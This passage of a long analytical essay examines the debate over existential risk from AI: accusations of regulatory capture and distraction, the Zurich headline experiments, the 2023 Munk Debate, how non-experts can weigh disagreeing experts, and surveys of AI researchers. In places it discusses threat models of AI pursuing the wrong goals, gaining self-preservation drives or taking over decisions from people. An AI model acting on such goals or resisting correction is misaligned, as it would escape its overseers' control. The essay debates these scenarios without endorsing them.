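Self-interest, which the dissenters allege, can make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence that AI is safe. To use invented numbers, imagine a reader who starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that good evidence of the danger exists. A professor with nothing to gain would warn 80% of the time after seeing such evidence and 10% of the time without it, so the professor's warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 47%. An executive who benefits from fear might warn 80% of the time with the evidence and 60% without it, so that warning should raise the estimate only to about 13%. If the executive would warn in any case, the estimate should stay at 10%.

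A financial interest is a reason to give less weight to reassurances as well as warnings. If a chip seller would deny the danger whether or not it was real, the denial is not evidence that the danger is absent.

### What the companies asked for

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as industry influence on policymakers that results in a policy harmful to the public interest. A company's failed attempt to get a harmful rule does not meet this definition.

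Ng's accusation follows economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, in which established firms support strict rules to keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024 and found that most feared the opposite, that industry would get weak rules or none. Their examples came from the EU's AI Act, where companies had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and narrow the definition of an advanced model. Most of the experts did not think US policy had been captured. The sample was small and included no one from companies that build general-purpose models, but the interviewees had watched the lobbying closely. The paper also cites LeCun's 2023 posts as an example of corporate actors making accusations of capture that seem self-serving.

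Other evidence from those years also suggests that technology companies did not want strict regulation. According to a commentary in Fortune (2023), technology executives had a history of welcoming regulation in public while their lobbyists fought it in private. In 2024 OpenAI and Meta both opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill for the largest models. OpenAI's opposition makes it less likely that the company mainly wanted strict rules to hold back Meta's open models, because the bill could have done that.

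By the summer of 2026 the companies were asking for more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three proposals that their leaders published within five weeks:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block the release of a model from its first day.
- Hassabis wanted a standards body like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. Its reviews would begin as voluntary and could become compulsory.
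- Altman wanted an American-led international forum, similar to the UN's nuclear agency. It would certify companies and countries, and use access to advanced models and markets to make them comply.

Hassabis's plan comes closest to Jordan's description of companies that want to control their own regulation. Amodei's is much harder to explain that way, because the agency could stop Anthropic from selling its main product. He had reason to take that risk seriously, since the US government had already intervened that summer over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

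All three proposals apply only to the most powerful models, so most start-ups would be exempt. But a start-up building one of these models would face a certification process designed for companies that already have lawyers and security teams. All three leaders also wanted federal rules instead of a patchwork of state rules, which would be safer in some ways and certainly cheaper for their companies. The charge that they want regulation to keep out competitors is therefore plausible for a few future rivals at the top of the market, but not for the industry in general.

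The companies had not got what they wanted either. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* that President Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI when the leading companies called for a slowdown and an urgent federal law that September. They also cite a poll in which 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

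Ng told the senators to regulate applications such as medical devices, not the underlying technology, much as governments regulate cars and blenders but not electric motors. He also wanted stricter requirements for products with more users, and a law forcing the biggest platforms to share information. These rules might be good policy, but they would fall mainly on large companies and leave start-ups alone, which suits Ng's interests about as well as licensing suits Anthropic's.

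### The charge of distraction

In 15 of the 17 interviews Wei and colleagues conducted, interviewees mentioned agenda-setting as a way for industry to influence policy. A company can gain a lot by getting lawmakers to discuss one danger and not another. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, argued in 2023 that large technology companies were using a "quasi-religious ideology" about extinction to protect their position, while copyright theft and lost jobs got less attention.

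People with very different politics have objected that warnings of extinction can do harm or distract from present problems. Melanie Mitchell thought that talk of extinction could itself be harmful, and Margaret Mitchell objected that it overlooked discrimination and hate speech. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) attributes a similar complaint to LeCun. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that constant attention to the end of the world had worsened the harms AI already causes. Ng told senators that Congress and the White House had limited time for AI and might spend it on the wrong problems. He added that some students were avoiding the field because they did not want to contribute to human extinction.

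This argument is in tension with the charge of regulatory capture. Ng fears that the warnings will lead to too much regulation, whereas Whittaker fears that they will let companies escape it. Both could happen if governments set strict rules for powerful models but weak rules on copyright and employment. They are different failures, though, so each claim needs its own evidence.

The distraction charge also depends on the assumption that concern is limited, so that people who worry more about extinction will worry less about biased hiring software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that assumption.

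### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to run many tests and report only those that worked.

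Participants fell into four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, all of them real, in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

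In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophe, present harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi realised that "capable" could mean either likely or serious, so in the second experiment they instead asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions.

The extinction headlines did make people more worried about extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If concern were limited, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The changes for people who read the extinction headlines were as follows:

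| Rating of present harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 5-point scale | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Capability, 10-point scale | Not measured | Not measured | +0.14 |
| Impact, 10-point scale | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood, 10-point scale | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the +0.18 result is clearly significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and it is evidence against the claim that the warnings distract from present harms. The −0.42 result is the only one that supports the claim, but it narrowly misses significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on a calculation from the third experiment's published figures, a drop of more than about 0.2 points on any of the ten-point scales is unlikely.

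People were also already more worried about present harms than about extinction. They rated AI as more capable of causing present harms and more likely to do so, even after reading about catastrophe. They thought the impact of each would be about equally large, even though extinction would kill everyone.

This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or lost jobs. But participants read five headlines and answered immediately, whereas the critics are concerned about years of coverage. The researchers also chose what everyone read, so the experiments don't test whether newspapers run articles about extinction in place of articles about biased software, which could leave readers unaware of the bias.

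They don't test lawmakers either, who have to divide limited time among risks, whereas a person using a rating scale can rate every risk highly. The Senate forums offer a little evidence. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) called the session on doomsday scenarios the eighth and second-to-last, so it was one of nine. The subject therefore didn't dominate the schedule, although a count of meetings doesn't show which subject senators took most seriously. The EU's AI Act lists loss of control in the same paragraph as disinformation and major accidents, so at least one legislature considered both loss of control and more immediate harms.

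The critics may have their best case on funding, because money a foundation spends on one problem can't be spent on another. But the strength of that case depends on what the money would otherwise have paid for. Hinton and Bengio wanted safety funding to come out of AI research budgets, most of which would otherwise go towards making the systems more powerful. A charity that moves its grants from work on algorithmic discrimination to work on extinction risk is a much clearer case of distraction, and asking people to rate headlines can't show how often that happens.

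## The Munk Debate of June 2023

Melanie Mitchell made the charge of distraction at a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. She and LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark, who supported the resolution "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The Canadian debate series sold out Roy Thomson Hall for the event, according to its *Munk Dialogue on AI*. Mitchell had also opposed Stuart Russell in a February 2021 debate for the series on whether the quest for true AI was "one of the great existential risks of our time", as the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) reported.

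The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, gave each debater six minutes for an opening statement and three for a rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements followed. The audience voted by phone at the start, and the organisers planned a second vote at the end. The side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. In the first vote, 67% supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Griffiths later called the 92% extraordinary and possibly a record for the series, according to Karl von Wendt's summary, *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*.

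### The arguments on stage

Tegmark spoke first. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, he argued that technology's "blast radius" had grown from rocks to bombs to nuclear weapons, and that superhuman AI would have a larger one still. He thought LeCun's plan to make AI safe by gradual refinement suited weaker technologies but not one that powerful. He then described three ways superhuman AI could end badly: an AI with the wrong goals, a malicious person with an obedient AI, and the slow handover of decisions to machines.

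LeCun admitted that existing AI systems might be uncontrollable and offered his objective-driven design as the remedy. He wanted engineers to build in something like emotions, including empathy. He also wanted future AI to be as open as Wikipedia, with millions of people contributing to it and checking it, and predicted that this would bring a new age of enlightenment.

Bengio argued that the brain is a biological machine, so there is no scientific reason why people couldn't build a machine as clever. He said that once the method was available, someone could use it to do harm. He added that it would also be an existential disaster if people survived but were at the mercy of machines. He said he was open to arguments for not worrying but had not heard a convincing one.

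Mitchell called the fears unfounded speculation and went through the scenarios. She thought terrorists could already find instructions for weapons online, and that a plot to kill everyone would need a string of very unlikely events to get past so many institutions and safeguards. Before the debate, Griffiths had asked each debater which opposing argument deserved the most credence, and Mitchell had told The Hub that the bad actor scenario was "the only plausible one". LeCun named the problem of designing AI for safety, which he believed he had solved. Tegmark and Bengio named no opposing argument and talked about their hopes for research and regulation.

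Mitchell's most interesting argument was that it makes no sense to imagine an AI that is smarter than people in every way but fails to see that someone who asks it to fix climate change doesn't want humanity dead. The usual reply is that a machine could understand this and not care. Tegmark came close to making that reply when he said that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse, but a commenter under von Wendt's post thought he and Bengio had missed the chance to say it plainly.

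She and Russell had run into the same difficulty two years earlier. According to the blog post *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Russell used "intelligence" to mean the ability to shape the future in pursuit of any goal, while Mitchell meant something closer to friendly good sense. She has a point about ordinary English, since few people would call a corporation intelligent for pursuing one rigid goal very effectively. But her definition only changes which machines count as intelligent, and a very capable machine without good sense would be just as dangerous whatever we called it.

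In the rebuttals, each side tried to make the other prove its case. Tegmark asked LeCun and Mitchell for evidence that AI was safe, and for their probabilities and plans. LeCun said nobody could disprove the science-fiction scenarios, but that the risk was negligible because engineers would work up step by step from machines about as clever as a mouse. Mitchell recalled the failed predictions of superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 1960s.

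Bengio took up the philosopher Bertrand Russell's example of a teapot in space, which nobody can disprove but nobody has reason to believe in. He said there was no evidence for the teapot but clear evidence that AI was improving. He also told LeCun that proposing solutions to the safety problem "means that there is a problem that needs to be fixed".

Both sides also drew comparisons with medicine. Tegmark wanted AI companies to have to show that their products are safe before selling them, as drug companies must. Mitchell compared calls to restrict AI with calls to halt vaccines because of baseless fears. Her comparison is reasonable for software that helps doctors diagnose disease, because a vaccine in use has already passed its trials. The new drug is a better comparison for a superhuman machine, which nobody had built, let alone tested.

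The discussion later turned to Tegmark's slow handover. Mitchell and LeCun's side replied that people had once expected writing to ruin memory and calculators to ruin reasoning, but had adapted and gone on to do more. LeCun compared AI to the printing press and recalled early alarm about trains and jazz. The other side answered that when machines became stronger than people during the Industrial Revolution, people moved to work that needed brains, but if machines were better at both, people would have no other kind of work to move to. This is a good answer if such machines are coming. LeCun, unlike Mitchell, didn't deny that they were, so the argument was harder for him to meet.

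### How LeCun and Mitchell differed

Tegmark joked about the difference between his opponents with a story about a boat heading for a waterfall. In the story, Bengio had heard there might be a waterfall ahead, Mitchell wasn't convinced it existed, and LeCun said they would work out what to do when they got there.

| | LeCun | Mitchell |
|---|---|---|
| Is superhuman AI in prospect? | Yes, though important parts are missing | Not in the foreseeable future |
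| Will language models lead to it? | No | No |
| Could LeCun's own research lead to it? | Yes | No |
| Why won't it turn on people? | Engineers will build in safe objectives | A machine that clever would understand what people want |
| What about malicious users? | Good people will have more powerful AI | AI adds little to what they can already do |
| What harm do the warnings do? | They hold back useful innovation | They distract from disinformation and bias |

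Von Wendt, who thinks AI poses an existential threat, suspected that this disagreement helped Mitchell and LeCun. He thought Mitchell's blunt dismissal made LeCun look like a moderate between her and Bengio and Tegmark at the other extreme, so undecided listeners may have sided with him.

Two different objections can also be stronger than one, because the resolution fails if either Mitchell is right that the machines aren't coming or LeCun is right that engineers can control them. But a listener who gave Mitchell an even chance of being right, and LeCun an even chance if she was wrong, would be left with a 25% chance that both were wrong. Even 99% confidence in each of them leaves one chance in 10,000, which is far higher than the chance of the asteroid strike to which LeCun compared the risk. Both could be wrong without everyone dying, so these aren't probabilities of extinction, but they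 show how much more confidence it takes to call the risk negligible than to say that things will probably be fine.

Mitchell's half of the case requires high confidence that certain advances in AI are decades away. In *Munk AI debate*, a post published five days after the event, Steven Byrnes wrote that he didn't think anyone should be 99% sure that a given advance is more than 30 years away. Thirty years before the debate, few researchers worked on deep learning, and people boasted about home computers with 8 megabytes of memory. Byrnes agreed with Mitchell that language models were a dead end, but he said other researchers were already working on the abilities she thought they lacked. He also disagreed that 30 years was beyond the foreseeable future, since governments plan for the climate of 2100.

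*Munk Debate on AI*, a post from October 2025, defends LeCun's view that making AI safe by trial and error as it improves is not reckless. It argues that a partner for LeCun who shared this view would have been better. The two would then have had to spend the debate showing that trial and error works.

### Talking past each other

Byrnes also favours the resolution and puts the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years above 10%. But he blamed both sides and Griffiths for much of the confusion, because they kept drifting from the resolution to other questions.

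One of these was when dangerous AI would arrive. The resolution gives no date, and Byrnes pointed out that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit Earth in 2123, nobody would hesitate to call it an existential threat. He complained that Bengio came close to conceding that the danger is worth worrying about only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away.

All four debaters also moved back and forth between whether AI was dangerous and what governments should do about it. Byrnes illustrated the difference with alcoholism, which he thinks is a big problem even though he doesn't want Prohibition back. Similarly, he thought AI was a very big problem but was mildly opposed to banning the largest training runs.

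Byrnes was hardest on the distraction argument, which Mitchell used in her opening and closing statements. In her closing, she accused Hinton of playing down bias and misinformation and focusing instead on machines taking over. Byrnes replied that the argument assumes the resolution is false. He reasoned that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone would deserve attention even if other causes then got less, and that a vanishingly small chance would deserve none anyway. He is right that the argument can't settle the resolution, though it may still be sensible to make it to someone who already thinks the risk is tiny.

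The four never agreed on what "poses an existential threat" meant either. Griffiths read out Bostrom's definition of existential risk, but it sets no minimum probability for a disaster. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark's "We're just arguing that the risk is not zero percent" next to LeCun's "the risk is negligible". Both statements can be true. On Tegmark's reading, even Ng's one in 10 million would count as an existential threat, so the dissenters could have lost the vote even if they were right about the risk. The 2025 post suggests debating whether to slow down AI research or whether to publish the most advanced models instead. Either question would have given the audience something definite to vote on.

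In his closing statement, LeCun said people had found countermeasures to earlier technological dangers, and mentioned the fears about the year-2000 software bug. The bug did little damage, but companies and governments had taken the warnings seriously and spent years repairing their code, so it was an odd example for his side. Tegmark spoke last. He asked for humility and told the audience they didn't have to be certain to vote yes.

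### The vote

Then the voting system failed. Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for now and promised to email a ballot to everyone who had bought a ticket. Von Wendt used the recording to count the raised hands of the people seated behind the stage and found almost a tie, but those people were a small and unrepresentative part of the audience.

The video gave the result as 61% to 39% for the resolution, which the organisers later changed to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) now records "Swing: -3% (Con team win)", while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reported a gain of 4%. Rounding could explain the difference, since a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is nearly four points, but three if both figures are rounded first.

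Three points is a very small change. Nobody has published the number of votes, but suppose that 1,000 people voted each time and that the two groups were independent samples of the audience. The standard error, which measures how far the change would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.67 × 0.33 / 1,000 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

or about 2 points. A shift of 3 points or more in one direction or the other would then happen about one time in six even if opinion in the hall hadn't moved. With 300 votes each time the standard error would be nearly 4 points, larger than the shift itself.

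The samples weren't independent, because many people must have voted both times. If everyone in the hall had done so, there would be no sampling error, and the 3-point shift would be a real but small change of opinion. But the second vote was held by email, and people who filled in the ballot may differ from those who didn't.

If nobody changed their mind, 670 of 1,000 people would still support the resolution and 330 would still oppose it. If 70% of the supporters and 80% of the opponents returned their ballots, the organisers would receive 469 votes for and 264 against, which matches the published result of 64% to 36%. Uneven response rates could also have hidden a larger swing. If 80% of supporters and 70% of opponents replied, a published 64% would mean that true support had fallen to about 61%, a drop twice as large as the official one.

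The early figure gives a concrete reason for this worry. If that figure came from the first ballots to arrive, people who answered quickly were more sceptical than those who answered late, and the late ballots shifted the total by as much as the official swing.

The scoring rule also favours the side that starts with fewer votes. Suppose the arguments were equally good and 9% of each side switched. The supporters would lose about 6 points and gain 3, so the dissenters would win by 3 without being more persuasive. The 9% figure is a modest assumption, since 92% of the audience said they might change their minds.

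LeCun and Mitchell therefore won by the rules, but nearly two-thirds of the audience's ballots still supported the resolution. A notice from Munk Debates (2023) reported both results, under a headline saying that AI posed an existential threat "according to Munk Debates crowd", although a few people had come round to the other view. It also said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but the votes show only the net change. If 13% had moved one way and 10% the other, the swing would still be 3 points, but almost a quarter of the audience would have changed sides.

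### Who argued better

Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily and wrote his post to explain why they hadn't. One reason he gave was LeCun's place in the middle. He also thought that Mitchell's arguments, such as that people have always feared new technology and that newspapers exaggerate, were familiar to almost anyone, while the case for danger needs ideas that most people have never met, such as instrumental goals. He suggested pairing Bengio next time with someone more extreme, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, so that Bengio would look like the moderate.

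He called these ideas highly speculative. They also explain something that may not have happened, since he wrote when the published figure was 61% and the later figure halved the swing. The advice about Yudkowsky seems particularly risky, because a listener who found him alarming as a partner might have thought less of Bengio.

Others thought the better side had won. Tim Scarfe and David Foster strongly agreed with Mitchell when they discussed the debate on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. They complained that Tegmark never explained how his "blast radius" would lead to extinction, and that Bengio had no evidence that machines would come to want to preserve themselves. They also criticized LeCun for being too general. Scarfe and Foster objected that nobody had shown that the AI of the day was an existential threat, though none of the debaters had tried to show this. Bengio had told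 The Hub just before the debate that he did not consider GPT-4 dangerous by itself.

Wilberg, a commenter, offered a simpler explanation for a small shift towards the dissenters. People who followed the news in 2023 had already heard a lot about AI wiping out humanity, but they had probably heard far fewer detailed arguments against that prediction, so those arguments were more likely to change their minds.

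A reader who replied to von Wendt fits that explanation in reverse. This reader thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points and regretted that the organisers had invited Tegmark, but came away closer to Bengio's view because the dissenters had only said things the reader already knew and agreed with.

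## What a non-expert can infer when eminent scientists disagree

The audience in Toronto heard the arguments, but most people learn only that one famous scientist says AI could kill everyone and that another, who won the same prize, says it won't. Both statements carry weight with people who can't judge the claim themselves. Whether they cancel out depends on how reliable the speakers are and whether they reached their opinions separately.

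### Goldman's five tests

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. His novice has no opinion on the subject worth relying on and no prospect of becoming an expert in time. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman thought there were five kinds of evidence to look for:

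- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of the two, including the degrees and prizes they have won
- any interests or biases that might distort their judgement
- how often each has been right before

Non-experts can learn only a limited amount from the arguments, because many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that outsiders can't tell whether they are true. But a novice can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other does not. Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers are a poor guide, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. In their 2019 exchange about the coffee robot, LeCun and Russell each had a reply to nearly everything, but there are gaps in what LeCun and Hinton have said elsewhere. LeCun told The Hub that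 he had a solution to the safety problem but did not know whether it worked. Hinton gives a 10% chance of disaster and says that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. LeCun's gap is more serious, because his confidence depends on finding a solution that works, whereas Hinton's case for acting would still hold if his estimate were several times too high.

The opinions of third parties hardly distinguish Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, who won the Turing Award together for the same work. Hinton has since shared a Nobel Prize in physics and Bengio has more citations, but LeCun's standing isn't low enough by comparison for a novice to ignore him. Goldman treats a credential as a sign that those who award it think the holder has mastered the field's methods and basic facts. The ACM certified that all three knew how to make neural networks work, without considering their views on human extinction.

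To show how much money can matter, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. LeCun worked for Meta during most of the dispute, while Hinton had left Google and Bengio was at a university. This test favours Hinton and Bengio, but only slightly, because LeCun held the same opinion before Meta had language models to defend and kept it after he left.

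Goldman thinks experts' track records may be a novice's best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. His example is an eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, in 2130. Only someone with special knowledge can predict it now, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether the prediction was right.

All three prizewinners have one impressive success as forecasters, since they kept working on neural networks when most of their colleagues had given up on them. Their later records are more mixed. LeCun underestimated what language models would do in mathematics and software. Hinton overestimated deep learning in 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because it would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still training radiologists. Bengio said in 2023 that researchers might need a few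 years to a few decades to give models something like deliberate thought. Models that reason at length before answering came out the following year, so if they count, he also underestimated the pace of progress.

A non-expert has some reason to trust LeCun less than Bengio about how fast language models will improve. Their past predictions are much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct prediction of it, and a year without a disaster doesn't show that the next will be safe.

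### Two warnings and one denial

The remaining test is whether other experts agree. People who are worried about AI often use it, pointing out that two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award are worried too. Goldman worked out when a second expert's agreement should count as additional evidence, and an example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes.

Suppose an expert warns the public with probability 0.8 if the risk is serious and 0.3 if it isn't, and otherwise denies the risk. As with self-interested warnings, each statement multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by its probability if the risk is serious divided by its probability if it isn't.

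For an expert who misses a serious risk 20% of the time and gives a false alarm 30% of the time, a warning multiplies the odds of a serious risk by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67, and a denial multiplies them by 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. One of each multiplies the odds by about 0.76, so they nearly cancel. The denial is slightly stronger evidence because this expert gives false alarms more often than they miss serious risks. If both error rates were 20%, the warning and the denial would cancel exactly.

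| What the listener hears | Odds change by a factor of | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 2.67 | 23% |
| One warning, one denial | 0.76 | 8% |
| Two independent warnings, one denial | 2.03 | 18% |
| Two warnings, one denial, but the second warning only echoes the first | 0.76 | 8% |
| Two warnings, one denial, and the second expert copies the first half the time | 1.05 | 10.5% |

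A second expert who merely repeats the first adds no evidence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing from hearing a thousand followers agree, because they would agree even if he were wrong. The second opinion counts only if the second expert is less likely to agree when the first is wrong than when the first is right. In the last row of the table, the second expert copies the first half the time and judges independently the other half. The second warning then has a probability of 0.9 if the risk is serious and 0.65 if it isn't, so it multiplies the odds of serious risk by only 1.38.

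Hinton and Bengio fall between these cases. They have known each other for decades, grew alarmed in the same spring after seeing the same language models, and have signed several of the same statements. But Bengio took part in the 2019 Facebook exchange where Russell made his argument, and did not accept it then. Goldman counts people as partly independent if they listen to another person's reasons, look for flaws in them and then agree, which fairly describes Bengio. The dissenters also do well on this test. LeCun trained under Hinton and still disagrees with him, and Ng, Mitchell and Jordan each have their own reasons for rejecting the warnings.

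"Two of three" is also a weak majority, because at least two of any three people will give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The result depends on whom one counts. Adding Ng, Mitchell and Jordan to the three prizewinners makes it four to two against the warnings, and adding Russell and Christiano as well makes it four to four.

A non-expert can also mistakenly count the same opinion twice. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Chivers reported Christiano's warning as support for Coxon's. Christiano had worried about this for years, so he was not echoing a junior colleague. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of possible dangers, had already listed his probability of catastrophe as 46%, so anyone who had taken his opinion into account in 2025 had little reason to become more worried when he repeated it.

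Two warnings against one denial only double the odds that the risk is serious, even if the warnings are fully independent. That matters to an undecided listener, but someone who began with a one in 1,000 belief that the risk is serious would end up at about one in 500. Endorsements from three people can't replace an argument, whichever side has the majority.

### Whether building AI makes someone a good forecaster

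The example assumed that experts are more likely to warn when the danger is real. A common objection is that they aren't, because someone can know how to build a neural network without knowing what it will do to society. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks the more basic question of why an expert's judgement should count as evidence at all.

If AI scientists would warn just as often when the risk isn't serious as when it is, every factor in the table becomes 1. Neither Hinton's warning nor LeCun's denial is then evidence about the risk. A dissenter who uses this objection to dismiss Hinton therefore can't also cite LeCun's Turing Award as a reason for reassurance.

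It is also too sweeping. Part of the question is how quickly machines will improve and whether engineers can control them, and people who build the machines ought to know more about that than the rest of us. Another part is what companies and governments will do under pressure, and Hinton has no obvious advantage over a historian in predicting that.

The evidence casts doubt on AI researchers' forecasts about the technical part, however. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting", and the results support this warning. The combined forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of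 the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, but it took three. The researchers also put even odds on machines doing every human task better and more cheaply by 2047, but on machines doing every human occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks.

Their answers about extinction have a similar flaw. Each respondent got one of three versions of the question at random, and all three asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is close to the usual meaning of an existential threat.

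| Question | Replies | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI advances cause it? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Will it happen because people cannot control AI? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Will AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Yet the researchers who were asked the narrower question gave a median probability twice as high as those asked the broader one.

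The form of a question can matter even more than this. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The low answers came from people who had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Hinton's 10% and Ng's one in 10 million are also a million times apart, so two people with the same vague feeling about AI could conceivably give these two numbers. Katja Grace replies in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey, that as far as she knows only one study has found so large an effect. She adds that if reflection had the same effect as the examples, researchers who have thought more about the subject should give much lower numbers, but theirs are similar or somewhat higher.

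### Claims to speak for most scientists

Researchers who forecast poorly can still report what they believe, and both sides have claimed that the profession agrees with them. LeCun wrote in October 2023 that very few academics believed in the doomsday scenarios, and that Hinton, Bengio and Russell were exceptions. In the survey Grace and colleagues were running that month, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median estimate was 5% among both academics and people in industry. LeCun was right if he meant that few researchers consider such a disaster likely, but in that case Hinton is not an exception, because he doesn't consider it likely either.

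Some of the people who are worried also exaggerate their support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. It relies partly on a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The other 62% gave it less, and 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* quotes the mean of 14.4% as the researchers' estimate of extinction within a century, but a minority with very high estimates pulled up that mean, and the median was 5%. The survey does support the claim that most AI researchers in 2023 thought the risk was too large to dismiss.

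Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer a survey of AI researchers after reading its questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective, and argued that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Only 15% of those invited took part, and if many researchers who shared his view also declined, the published risk figures are too high.

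AI Impacts has a good answer to the worry about who took part in its survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end. Among respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%, so enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. But this doesn't answer Dietterich's other complaint, since someone who has never thought about extinction may write 5% just because they were asked for a number.

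In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported a survey from the summer of 2024 with 4,260 usable responses. To avoid suggesting an answer, they asked researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* in its headline with "Our survey suggests not".

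The survey asked researchers for their biggest worry about AI, so it doesn't show how many are worried about extinction. Even the most common answer, malicious use, came from less than 11%. Only 4.5% named bias and 1.3% named damage to the environment, but that doesn't mean the rest are unconcerned about those problems. The team also counted worries about alignment and control, another 4%, separately from extinction, although many people who fear extinction do so because of those worries. Only about 4% of the people invited gave usable responses, a much lower share than in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

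The two surveys are compatible. Many researchers give extinction a chance of 5% or more when asked for a number, but few think of it first when they consider what could go wrong. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, a view quite different from both Hinton's and LeCun's.

The dissenters did have majority support on one question. In a survey of 475 AAAI members, also cited by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across all kinds of tasks. LeCun and Mitchell had been saying so for years. But the survey predates the mathematical results of 2026, and some members may have changed their minds.

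Support among AI researchers for slowing AI development seems to have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two questions were different, so part of the increase may come from the wording. Researchers might also want to slow down without expecting extinction, for example to have more time to deal with job losses or cyberattacks.

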